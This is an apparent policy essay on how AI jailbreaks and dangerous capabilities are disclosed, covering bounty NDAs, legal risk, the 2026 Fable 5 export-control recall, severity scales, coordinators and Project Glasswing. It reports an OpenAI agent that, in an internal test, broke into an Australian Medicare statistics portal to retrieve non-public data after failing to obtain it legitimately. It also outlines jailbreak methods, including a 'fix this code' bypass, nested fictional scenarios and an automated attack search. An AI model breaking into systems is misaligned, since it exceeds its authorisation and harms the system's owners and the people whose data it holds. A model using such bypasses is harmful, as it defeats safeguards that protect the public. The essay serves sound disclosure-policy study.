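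This is a reason to withhold prompts and answers, perhaps permanently, but a much weaker reason to forbid a researcher from saying that she found a universal jailbreak in March and that the company took four months to block it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an NDA that would cover harmful outputs and full prompts but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. It would also let them inform governments and other affected developers. They argue that the current agreements protect companies' reputations more than the public, since outsiders can't learn how often the safeguards fail or how long repairs take.

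Katie Moussouris, who set up Microsoft's first bounty programme, asks why anyone would sign an NDA to tell a company what is wrong with its product, especially when the company might not pay. Participants in the biology programmes take that risk, because the company decides whether a submission counts. If it rejects one, the participant can't publish it or appeal to anyone else. Commenters on the technology forum Hacker News made the same complaint about OpenAI's programme, and one with relevant interests said signing was "a lot to ask". We can't tell from a few comments how many skilled people stay away. The companies could publish the number of applicants who withdrew after seeing the agreement, but haven't.

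The NDA also binds only the people who sign it. In the earlier example of the unilateralist's curse, ten finders each have a 10% chance of publishing when they shouldn't. If one of them joins a bounty programme and keeps quiet, the chance that at least one finder publishes falls only from 65% to 61%. The people whom a company accepts after vetting may also be the least likely to have posted a weapons jailbreak anyway. An open channel with a publication date would give the other nine a reason to wait.

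Anthropic has set a 30-day deadline for serious flaws that Claude finds in other people's software but none for jailbreaks that outsiders find in Claude, which makes its jailbreak terms harder to defend. Anthropic could reasonably say that a classifier update is a less final fix than a software patch. That would justify publishing less about a jailbreak, or publishing it later, but not leaving the date entirely to Anthropic, which would be embarrassed by the disclosure.

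### Ninety days for a flaw in ChatGPT

On 11 July 2023, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, several of them at Google DeepMind, discovered that they could make ChatGPT reproduce text it had been trained on, including some people's contact details. They told OpenAI on 30 August and gave it 90 days before publishing, citing the normal practice for security flaws. They published the method on 28 November, when the 90 days ended, in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*. They had also informed the makers of other models in the study.

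The finders didn't have to negotiate an NDA or wait for OpenAI's permission, and OpenAI knew roughly when the details would come out. As with Project Zero's reports on Microsoft, some of the finders worked for a competitor, Google. The fixed deadline helped because it left them less room to choose a date that suited their employer.

The case was fairly easy for this approach because the flaw exposed private data, a problem security teams already knew how to think about, and publishing it did not help anyone build a weapon. Nasr and colleagues also distinguished between blocking their particular attack and fixing the model's tendency to memorise its training data, which would take much longer, and they published without waiting for that fix.

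A 90-day deadline may be far too long for fixing a jailbreak, since a developer can sometimes retrain a classifier within a day. But if a developer missed the deadline for a biological jailbreak, publishing the full prompt would be reckless, and the developer would know that a responsible finder was unlikely to do it. The finder could more believably threaten to announce on the deadline that the model still had an unfixed universal jailbreak and to describe its severity. That would embarrass the company without giving attackers the method, although it would also tell them which model to try.

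### The legal risks of testing

A researcher who tests for jailbreaks usually breaks a contract by doing so, because developers' usage policies forbid people from trying to obtain harmful outputs. The company can close her account, which can end a research project even if nobody threatens to sue. Anonymity matters to finders partly because signing a report means admitting that they broke the rules.

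US law adds to the uncertainty. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation, or beyond what the user is authorised to access, and allows prosecutions and private lawsuits. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who are entitled to access information do not break this law merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. The ruling probably helps someone who types unusual prompts into her own account, but courts have not settled whether getting past a model's safeguards counts as entering a part of the system that was closed to her.

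In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to bring charges under this law for good-faith security research. The policy does not stop a company from suing. It also defines such research as work on security flaws, so it may not cover testing whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice or treats some groups unfairly.

The second law is the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which had worried Niels Ferguson two decades earlier. Its limits on bypassing technical controls also cover software. The US government has exempted good-faith security research. But in October 2024 it rejected a similar exemption for research into bias and other harmful behaviour in AI models, partly because the researchers' difficulties seemed to come from the companies' control of their platforms rather than from copyright law.

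Microsoft used both laws in a December 2024 lawsuit against people accused of using stolen customer credentials to reach its AI service and bypass its safeguards. A researcher using her own account in good faith is in a far stronger position, but she would still have to pay a lawyer to argue that her case is different.

A researcher who finds that a model can generate sexual images of children may commit an offence by saving the images as proof or attaching them to a report, because possessing such images is a crime in many places even if an AI model generated them. Longpre and colleagues found that few reporting systems warn people about this. FLARE-AI has a question about such material at the start and, if the report involves any, directs the finder to the appropriate authorities instead of accepting the report.

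### Safe harbour for AI research

In March 2024 Longpre and another group of researchers proposed a remedy in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. They asked developers to extend the usual legal safe harbour to good-faith testing of their models, and to add a technical safe harbour, a promise not to suspend researchers' accounts for such testing. That promise matters because most AI research depends on continued access to a company's servers, whereas the researcher with the router could keep testing at home even if the manufacturer objected.

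They recognised that attackers would claim to be researchers, so they suggested that universities or other independent bodies could vouch for people in advance, or that companies could give suspended researchers a proper appeal. Both ideas would take some of the decision about who counts as a researcher away from the company whose product was being tested.

Companies have adopted the legal promise more widely than the technical one. Piao and colleagues found safe-harbour clauses in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI, compared with 18% of those that did not. These figures overstate the protection for jailbreak research, because a company can promise not to sue people who follow its policy but exclude jailbreaks from that policy.

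Anthropic's disclosure policy has this gap. Anthropic promises not to take legal action against people who make a good-faith effort to follow the policy, but it alone decides whether they have done so. This promise does not mention account suspensions, and the policy does not cover adversarial testing of models. HackerOne now has a separate category for programmes that offer an AI safe harbour. The field for this is blank in HackerOne's record of Anthropic's bounty rules, which could mean that Anthropic declined to offer one or that nobody filled it in.

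Participants in Anthropic's closed biology programme get something closer to the technical safe harbour, because the company gives them a version of the model that they are authorised to attack. In exchange, they accept the NDA. An outsider remains free to publish but may have to test on an account that the company can close.

Each of these promises also binds only the company that makes it. If the researcher's jailbreak works on two companies' models, one company may ban her for testing it even if the other thanks her for reporting it.

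## Who judges and coordinates a jailbreak that affects many models?

In June 2026, US export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw a new model three days after its release because of a reported jailbreak. The company and the government disagreed about how dangerous the jailbreak was, and an outside expert who read the evidence said there had been no jailbreak. No independent body had the job of settling the question.

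### Eighteen days of export controls

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. It shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic says can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 had extra safeguards to block this. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had told the government about the release several times and officials hadn't objected.

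On Thursday evening, Amazon told officials that its researchers had got past the safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent himself, according to *Investor and Informant* in the newsletter AI Central. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. At 1 p.m. on Friday, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to an Anthropic source, who said officials gave no details of the threat. The export controls followed at about 5:30 p.m., barring all foreign nationals from using either model, including Anthropic's foreign staff in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone.

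Officials described a longer negotiation. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* repeats a *Wall Street Journal* report that they spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would never have imposed the controls if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access, instead of dismissing the problem as isolated. Both accounts could be true if officials spent hours discussing a jailbreak without handing over the evidence.

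Two other claims remain unsettled. *Politico* reported that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, which would make Amazon more like an invited tester than an outside finder. *Semafor* reported that officials suspected a group linked to China of already using the same method, but could not establish what evidence the officials had. Anthropic said officials had never raised this suspicion with the company.

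Amazon's interests were mixed. It had invested more than $8 billion in Anthropic and supplied much of Anthropic's computing power, but it also sold access to competing models. If Fable 5 became unavailable, Amazon could lose money on its investment but gain some from sales of those models.

In a coordinated disclosure, Amazon would have sent Anthropic the steps to reproduce the bypass, and the two companies would have agreed on a date for publishing it. Public accounts do not make clear when Anthropic first received those steps. About a day passed between Amazon's call and the shutdown, whereas Rain Forest Puppy's 2000 policy gave vendors five working days just to answer an email.

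### Was it a jailbreak?

Techzine's *'Fix this code'* describes the method as simple. Researchers gave Fable 5 code with publicly known flaws and asked for a security review, which the model refused to do. When they then asked it to fix the code, it did, and after a few more steps it also wrote test scripts. Anthropic says that in one case the model produced code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Katie Moussouris read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her, and said she was the only outside expert to have read it. She argued that no jailbreak had occurred, because defenders need AI models to find, fix and test flaws. More than a hundred security experts joined her in asking the government to lift the controls. The government, however, called what Amazon reported a jailbreak and described the company as a "highly credible trusted partner", according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents*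 (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

Part of this disagreement is about definitions. Longpre and colleagues count any behaviour that violates a safety or security policy as a flaw, whether the policy is written or implied. Fable 5's safeguards blocked the security review and the researchers got around them, so by this definition they had found a flaw, even if it was harmless. Moussouris was asking instead whether an attacker would gain anything.

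The policy definition gives the developer a lot of control over what counts as a jailbreak. Anthropic had deliberately set Fable 5 to refuse many harmless requests, and under this definition, getting around any of those refusals would count. A model that answers every question may be more dangerous, but nobody can jailbreak it because it has no safeguards to bypass. A definition based on harm avoids this problem but requires someone to measure the harm.

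Longpre and colleagues also distinguish a flaw from an *incident*, which is an event that has already caused harm, loss or a policy violation. If a group linked to China had really used the method, the case would have been an incident and the hurry would be easier to understand, but the public has seen the least evidence for that claim.

### Could weaker models do the same?

Anthropic tested whether withdrawing Fable 5 had kept anything from attackers. It says that many less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. All eight models it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the one exploit.

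Anthropic had a strong interest in this result because its most advanced product was offline. It also chose the comparison models and ran the tests itself. Others could check the finding if they had Amazon's report, but very few people outside the companies and the government have seen it. The finding is still plausible, because the flaws were already public and Moussouris also thought the work was routine after reading the report, although Anthropic had chosen to show it to her.

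The government could accept all this and still worry about the jailbreak. An official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they had not passed the bar Mythos set. On this view, the danger was that a technique that got an easy task past Fable 5's safeguards might also work for a task only a Mythos-class model could do. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos-class models, but it has not published results from harder tasks.

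The government's own testers, at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), are part of the Commerce Department, which imposed the controls. Tom's Hardware reported that CAISI reviewed the safeguards before the department lifted the controls on 30 June. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that was true of the original safeguards, the case for withdrawing the model looks weaker.

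The public knows CAISI's verdict mainly through Anthropic, and some accounts already claim more than Anthropic reported. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* says CAISI verified that Anthropic's new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but Anthropic's announcement doesn't attribute that figure to CAISI. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, said only that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, without saying how severe the jailbreak had been.

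The government had also tolerated other jailbreaks. CNAS notes that, according to Fable 5's model card (the document describing its tests), the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours. Within days the institute had extended it to longer tasks in which the model works with some independence, but nobody withdrew the model in response.

Outsiders could not tell why one jailbreak mattered more than another, because there was no published threshold for a recall. *Policy Pulse* criticised this at the time and added that there was no visible way to appeal the controls. The only organisations assessing the evidence were the developer, a finder with several business interests in the developer, and the government that had ordered the recall.

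### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Disputes like this will recur. In February 2026 the UK institute described an automated way to find jailbreaks using only a model's visible responses. It starts with a batch of harmful prompts that the model refuses, and adds random distortions to the text until the model stops refusing some of them. It then gradually removes the distortions while adjusting attack text added to the prompts to keep the success rate up. By the end, the attack text works on the undistorted prompts, and often on others too. The same procedure could be tried on any hosted model, so developers share the weakness even if each model needs its own attack text.

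In early July, Anthropic published a draft scale for ranking such findings, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). It had been working on the scale with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies also wanted a shared playbook for responding to jailbreaks. The draft covers only cybersecurity, and an assessor scores each jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain.** How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond the tools that already exist?
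- **Breadth.** On how many different targets or kinds of attack does the same technique work?
- **Ease of weaponization.** How much effort and skill with AI models does it take to turn the technique into a working attack?
- **Discoverability.** How easily can an attacker get hold of the technique?

The assessor adds the four scores, and the total falls into one of five levels: informational (CJS-0), low (1), medium (2), high (3) or critical (4). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0. Otherwise the assessor may raise the calculated level but never lower it. Reasons to raise it include a single very dangerous output, a weakness that will take a long time to fix, and a combination with other known jailbreaks.

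*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of Anthropic's examples. Anthropic rates a publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safeguards for many kinds of attack as CJS-4. It rates a harmless demonstration of a common attack on website databases, copied from tutorials, as CJS-0.

Another example uses Log4Shell, the main flaw in the Log4j logging software. If somebody had jailbroken a model into finding this flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have helped attackers a great deal and scored highly. A jailbreak that does the same today scores CJS-0, because ordinary security scanners now detect the flaw.

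CVSS, the scoring system used for software, rates the flaw itself, while CJS rates how much help the attacker gets. Log4Shell received the maximum CVSS score of 10 in 2021 and still has it, because it does as much damage to an unpatched machine as it did then. CJS's approach is sensible for jailbreaks, since blocking an answer achieves little if attackers can get it elsewhere.

### How the scale could mislead

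If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's finding gave attackers no capability gain and would have received CJS-0. But Anthropic and the government disagreed about the capability gain. Even with the scale as a common vocabulary, they would have needed somebody they both trusted to run the comparison.

The draft compares a jailbroken model with "widely available tools", including other models. This comparison is especially tricky when a jailbreak works on several models. Suppose five companies have equally capable models, and one technique gets past the safeguards of all five. Each company could report a capability gain of zero because attackers can use the other four models, even though blocking the technique everywhere would deprive attackers of something valuable. To avoid this result, assessors would have to leave out of the comparison any model that gives the answer only because of the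 same jailbreak.

A neutral coordinator would also want to know how many companies are affected, and none of the four axes counts them. Mozilla's bounty programme, 0DIN, uses a scale that does. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives this formula for a score out of 10:

Score = 10 × (0.25V + 0.15M + 0.3R + 0.3D)

V is the share of tested vendors whose models are affected, and M is the share of tested models affected. R is how well the technique adapts to different subjects, and D is how dangerous the outputs are. A jailbreak's score would rise by about 3.4 points if it was thought to work on one of five vendors and one of ten models but turned out to work on all of them. The formula has no separate term for what attackers could already do, so a jailbreak can score high even if its answers are available elsewhere.

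Under Anthropic's draft, a jailbreak can score zero on the discoverability axis if a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential, but that doesn't prevent anyone else from finding it. Eleven people reported the flaw in the online shop's software, and the first of them might have looked like its only finder. A jailbreak that took one afternoon to find should probably score higher than one that took months, even if its reporter keeps it confidential.

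Adding the scores can also hide important differences. A jailbreak that helps experts a great deal might score 4 for capability gain, 1 each for breadth and ease, and 0 for discoverability, for a total of 6. One that helps attackers only slightly could reach the same total with scores of 1, 2, 2 and 1. Anthropic allows assessors to raise a jailbreak's level, so an assessor could separate the two but does not have to.

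CNAS proposes four axes, including one that Anthropic's scale lacks. It would record whether a jailbreak works for only a single exchange, for a longer conversation, or for a long task that the model carries out largely alone. Resilient Cyber likewise argues that a jailbroken customer-service chatbot is much less dangerous than a jailbroken model that can operate a company's live systems. CVSS has a similar gap. In June 2026 CISA told US agencies to decide how urgently to patch based on whether a machine is exposed, whether attackers are already using the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much damage it does.

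Resilient Cyber's other objection is that the companies that own the scale also make the models being rated. The newsletter would prefer the scale to be owned by an established standards group such as OWASP, a non-profit that already has a draft scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The newsletter's author helped found that system, so he also has an interest in the outcome, but the companies' conflict of interest is real.

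So far the work has moved from one developer to a group. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, published the first version of its own framework for rating jailbreaks of cybersecurity safeguards. *Explained* (Kumari) lists OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the Forum's members. The framework grades jailbreaks by how much capability they give, how widely they apply and how easy they are to deploy. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* (Ferreira, 2026) describes the framework as similar to CVSS.

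### What CERT/CC has learned from AI cases

CERT/CC already coordinates the disclosure of flaws that affect many vendors, and some of its cases have involved AI. The usual process worked well for LeftoverLocals, a flaw in graphics chips that let one program read data another had left in the chip's memory, including a language model's answers. Researchers disclosed it in January 2024, after CERT/CC had spent several months coordinating with the major chip makers. The flaw exposed AI systems, but it was in ordinary hardware and software, so identifiable vendors could work on a fix.

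CERT/CC has also coordinated the disclosure of jailbreaks. In April 2025 it published a note on two that worked on chatbots from several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. One involved asking the chatbot to imagine a fictional scenario and then a second scenario inside it. CERT/CC considered the jailbreaks low in severity on their own but was concerned that the same weakness appeared in so many products. Some of the companies changed their services in response. A coordinator set up to handle software flaws can therefore get a report about a shared jailbreak to competing developers.

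CERT/CC's experience also shows that the usual process can run into trouble when it is hard to find every affected developer or unclear what counts as a vulnerability. CERT/CC defines a vulnerability as something that lets a person violate a stated or implied security policy, but AI developers often have not stated one in any detail. In their 2024 review of CERT/CC's AI cases, Householder and colleagues put the word "vulnerabilities" in quotation marks when describing what people had reported.

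Anthropic did not publish a detailed list of what Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards should and should not block until after the controls had ended. The list sorts requests into four groups, from prohibited tasks such as writing ransomware to benign ones such as fixing known flaws. Searching for flaws falls into different groups depending on whether other widely available models could find them. A coordinator would therefore have to test other companies' models to decide whether Fable 5's safeguards should have blocked a search.

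A jailbreak that produces instructions for a biological weapon would be even harder for CERT/CC to handle. CERT/CC would need specialists to judge whether the instructions are accurate, and its staff would have to work with answers that are themselves dangerous.

### FLARE-AI: one report for many developers

FLARE-AI, the reporting tool that Longpre and colleagues built, deals with an earlier step, getting the report to everyone who needs it. The finder first answers whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether somebody could use it maliciously, and whether it involves sexual images of children. The answers determine which questions come next. A finder can fill in up to 30 fields, but only six are compulsory.

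FLARE-AI asks for details that developers said they needed, such as the model's version and whether the finder used it through a website or another company's product. It then suggests recipients and produces a report in a standard format that their software can read. If the finder names a model, the suggestions include its developer, relevant coordinators and incident databases. The finder can send the report to any of them or download it without sending it. The tool doesn't keep a copy by default, so there is no central store of unfixed flaws for attackers to steal.

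Sending a report widely is useful for a biased answer or a minor jailbreak, but it can be dangerous for a powerful one. If each of 30 recipients had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking the report, the risk of a leak would be about 3%. The true rate could be much higher at organisations that are not used to embargoes, and some incident databases exist to publish what they receive. A finder with a universal biological jailbreak would do better to send the report only to a few developers they have chosen themselves.

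FLARE-AI also leaves the hardest parts of coordination to others: reproducing the jailbreak, deciding how severe it is and negotiating a publication date. Several organisations have promised to connect their systems to it, but Longpre and colleagues leave it to future research to measure whether the tool leads to more reports or faster fixes.

### Who could settle a dispute?

Several proposals would add a judge or a coordinator. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) suggested an independent panel to settle disagreements between finders and developers. Developers would also publish fuller descriptions of what their models are for, so the panel could judge the models against them.

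A related trial at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024 came close to this, but its judges were not independent. Nearly 500 people tested an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and a panel of people from the model's own safety programme decided which of their reports deserved a reward.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposed a disclosure centre that would pass reports to all the developers whose models might share a flaw and help to coordinate publication. Its role would be close to that of CERT/CC, but its staff would specialise in AI.

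A private alternative is the agreement that the Frontier Model Forum announced in March 2025, in which its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Competitors may speak more freely under such an agreement than they would to an outsider. But it leaves out independent finders and developers who haven't joined. Amazon also took its report on Fable 5 to the government, even though Amazon and Anthropic were both members.

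CNAS wants the government to have a permanent process instead, run by CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA). They would receive reports, reproduce each attack, test it on other companies' models, rate its severity and authorise publication. This process would have answered the main factual question about Fable 5. However, the NSA also collects software flaws for its own intelligence work, so it might want to keep a jailbreak of a foreign model secret. A Chinese developer would also have little reason to trust the NSA's verdict.

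An independent clearinghouse could do the same testing without belonging to the government or the developers.

| Body | Who pays? | Who can compel a fix? | Who sets the publication date? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | Mainly the US government | Nobody | CERT/CC, after 45 days by default |
| Adjudication panel | Not settled | Nobody, though a ruling adds pressure | Not the panel's main job |
| AI disclosure centre | Not settled | Nobody | The centre, with the finder and developers |
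| FLARE-AI | The groups that built it | Nobody | The finder, or a coordinator who receives the report |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Member companies | Nobody outside each company | The companies |
| CAISI and NSA process | The US government | The government, within its legal powers | The government |
| Independent clearinghouse | Would need a steady outside source | Nobody, unless a law gives it that power | The clearinghouse, if developers and finders agree |

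An independent clearinghouse would be expensive because it would need experts in several fields and permission to attack every major model. Developers could pay for it with a fixed annual fee, so that none of them could cut its funding after an unwelcome verdict. The clearinghouse would also have to decide which jailbreaks were too dangerous to describe to all its members.

Even without legal powers, a neutral body could announce on a set date that a model has an unfixed jailbreak, as a lone finder can. People would have more reason to believe the neutral body than to believe a finder who wants a reward or a company that sells a rival model.

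The government has more power than any of these bodies, but it used that power on Fable 5 before anyone had publicly established how serious the problem was. Anthropic has since promised to notify officials of significant jailbreaks and let them test its new safeguards. It has also promised to join a clearinghouse for cybersecurity vulnerabilities that the president directed the Treasury Department to lead in an order of 2 June. None of these promises requires Anthropic to warn rival developers whose models share a weakness.

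Even the government's power is limited when open-weight models have the same ability. Moussouris pointed out that the export controls did not cover such models or Chinese alternatives. While Fable 5 was offline, an attacker could still have asked Kimi K2.7 to write the same exploit.

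## Can a dangerous capability be disclosed like a vulnerability?

Amazon's report about Fable 5 alarmed officials because of what the model could do once someone bypassed its safeguards. Anthropic had already seen this kind of ability in an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, before the public could use it, and had to decide whom to warn about a capability in its own model.

### When the developer is the finder

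A researcher who finds a flaw in a router has information the manufacturer needs. The developer of an AI model is usually the first to know about a dangerous capability, because it tests the model and uses it internally for weeks before release. The people who need the warning are outside the company, for instance at a hospital whose computers the model could break into. Only the developer can change the model, but it can't repair the hospital's computers.

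A dangerous capability may also have no equivalent of a patch. Models get better at finding and exploiting bugs as they get better at programming, so it is hard to remove one skill and keep the other. Limiting access mostly gives likely targets time to strengthen their defences before somebody else builds an equally capable model.

When the finder and the vendor are the same company, nobody outside knows enough to threaten publication. Any deadline has to come from a law or a public promise, and it has to limit how long the company can wait before telling somebody.

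### Finders, a coordinator and defenders

O'Brien, Ee and colleagues adapted CVD to dangerous AI capabilities in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. They interviewed 66 experts and took their definition of a dual-use capability from an executive order by President Biden. The definition covers abilities that pose a serious risk to security or public safety, such as making it much easier for non-experts to build biological weapons, automating cyberattacks, or evading human control through deception.

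In their main example, a company tests a model partway through training and finds that it is far better than its predecessors at breaking into critical infrastructure. The company reports this to a coordinator, a single government office that collects such reports, sorts them and passes on the serious ones. In this case, the coordinator alerts CISA, which repeats the evaluation and warns the National Security Council. Meanwhile, the company tightens security around the model and adds restrictions on its use.

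Federal agencies then work with the company, using the model to find flaws in critical infrastructure so that the operators can patch them. A year later, a hostile state builds a similar model, but its attacks achieve little.

Finders can also be outside evaluators hired by the developer, independent researchers or government testers. They would report to both the developer and the coordinator, which would make it harder for the developer to hide an unwelcome result. O'Brien and colleagues call everyone who can reduce the danger a *defender*. Defenders include government agencies, other AI companies, cloud providers, and firms that make DNA to order and could refuse suspicious requests.

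They found no obvious agency to host the coordinator. The US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, was not a regulator, so companies might speak to it more freely. CISA already passed on warnings about cyber threats. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already received some reports about AI capabilities. *An Early Warning System For AI-Powered Threats To National Security*, a shorter IAPS memo, recommended BIS. But BIS also administers export controls, which the government used in June 2026 to take Fable 5 off the market. A company that expected the same treatment might hesitate to report.

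The scheme was meant to strengthen a reporting requirement in Biden's order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

### What starts the clock?

O'Brien and colleagues wanted the law to set reporting deadlines and cited two from cybersecurity. A 2022 US law calls for operators of critical infrastructure to report serious incidents within 72 hours, while federal agencies have one hour. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, proposed a five-day deadline for reporting any major improvement with imminent implications for national defence.

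It is harder to say when the five days begin. A break-in happens at a particular time, but a model may improve a little with each week of training, and its developer may see the danger only after trying better tools or prompts. Many of the experts O'Brien and colleagues interviewed thought the existing definitions were too vague. Under a vague definition, a cautious company might report everything and overwhelm the coordinator, while another might report nothing and plausibly claim that its model had never met it.

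Apollo Research, which tests models for signs of deception, suggests that developers report weaker abilities that tend to precede a dangerous one. They would do this as soon as they noticed such abilities, and before releasing the model. This would give defenders more time, but also more false alarms.

### Sharing warnings with rivals

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers report to other developers and independent experts as well as governments. Only governments would receive commercially sensitive details, such as plans for the next training run. Other developers and experts would learn about dangerous capabilities, accidents, near misses and safeguards. A company could therefore warn its competitors that its model had learned to write malware, but keep its training methods secret.

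Developers would receive reports only if they also contributed them. This condition gives developers a reason to join and stops them from collecting warnings while keeping their own problems secret. But a developer that stays out won't be warned, even if its model has the same dangerous capability and its customers know nothing about the arrangement. Dropping the condition would be safer for urgent dangers.

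Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that a duty to report test results could discourage companies from testing thoroughly. They suggest protecting companies from liability arising from taking part, and removing their names from the reports that rivals see. But only a few companies build the most advanced models, so a description of the test may be enough to identify the company. Kolt and colleagues leave open whether the duty to report should begin a set number of days before release or when a model reaches some level of risk.

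Kolt and colleagues' proposal would help a developer learn that its own model might share a danger found elsewhere. It says less about how to warn a hospital or a water company, which is the main purpose of the IAPS scheme. In biology, a system for passing on such warnings would have to be built almost from nothing. An article in War on the Rocks, a publication on defence and security, says that government and industry have no established channels for sharing information about biological risks from AI, whereas those for cyber threats are more developed.

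### Project Glasswing, an embargo on a capability

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic did something close to the IAPS example, but without a government coordinator. It let selected organisations use Mythos Preview to search for flaws in their own systems and in open-source code, but did not release the model to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* describes the purpose as giving defenders "a head start".

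The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Fortune (2026) reported that roughly 40 more organisations that build or maintain critical software received access. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, announced about 150 further members.

Like an embargo, this gave a small group time to prepare before everyone else. But members of an ordinary embargo share a secret, whereas Anthropic had publicly announced the ability and restricted only the use of the model. If each of 200 members had a 1 in 1,000 chance of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one breach would be about 18%. Anthropic could respond by closing that member's account, whereas a leaked exploit can't be withdrawn. But Anthropic could not recover the model's weights if somebody stole them.

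An ordinary embargo also ends on an agreed date, whereas a head start on a capability ends when attackers get a similar model, and neither Anthropic nor its partners control when that happens. If open-weight models stayed about eight months behind the best closed ones, attackers could have had a comparable model by about December 2026, or much sooner if another company released one.

### What the head start bought

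By June, the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic. That count does not measure how many repairs reached users. Apple or Microsoft can probably repair its own products faster than the open-source maintainers who received Anthropic's other reports and had patched only a small share of those flaws by November.

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, with its cyber abilities blocked, nine weeks after Glasswing's launch. Under the usual 90-day deadline, a vendor that received a report on launch day would still have had almost four weeks left. The 150 organisations that joined in June had a week before the release. The head start was therefore useful only if Fable 5's safeguards held, or if vendors worked much faster than the 90-day deadline requires.

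It is difficult to tell how many attacks all this prevented, because nobody can observe the same year without Glasswing, and Anthropic has an interest in a favourable answer. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, said that Anthropic's caution may be justified but that the restricted release had elements of a publicity stunt, and compared it with OpenAI's handling of GPT-2. Restricting a release does advertise a powerful product, but finding thousands of serious flaws is much better evidence of danger than OpenAI had in 2019, provided that most of them are real.

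### Who chose the members?

Anthropic chose the members, although it said it had worked closely with the US government and others before the June expansion. New members had to meet Anthropic's requirements. The list broadly follows CERT/CC's advice to first tell those who must write the fixes, since a fix by Apple or the Linux developers protects a great many people.

The choice also affected competition. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the named launch partners, and the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks could tell customers that they had access. Their rivals had no independent body to appeal to. CERT/CC also sometimes has to choose between competitors, but it doesn't sell products to them.

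According to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*, an official advisory told Australian government agencies that they did not need access to the most advanced models to stay protected and should fix long-neglected basics instead. This is sensible advice for an organisation that mostly installs other people's patches, but less reassuring for one that runs its own old software, which no Glasswing partner is likely to check.

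Two proposals would turn this kind of release into a general practice. Aspen Digital, a programme of the Aspen Institute, explicitly models its "Responsible Advanced Access" on CVD. IAPS's *Scaling Securely* summarises another report, which describes three levels of restriction, from promoting access to denying it by default. The latter recommends that developers try to give defenders an advantage even at the strictest level. Published criteria for membership would improve either proposal, because people will suspect that a company that selects its own customers as defenders is doing it for the money.

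### Twelve weeks before Australia heard

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) was researching medical spending in an internal test, without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get unpublished data from one Australian government body, the agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data.

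The break-in had already happened, so this was an incident, but it also revealed what the agent could do without being asked. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from documents the government released in November.

| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
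| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw and take the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute hear of it | 92 |

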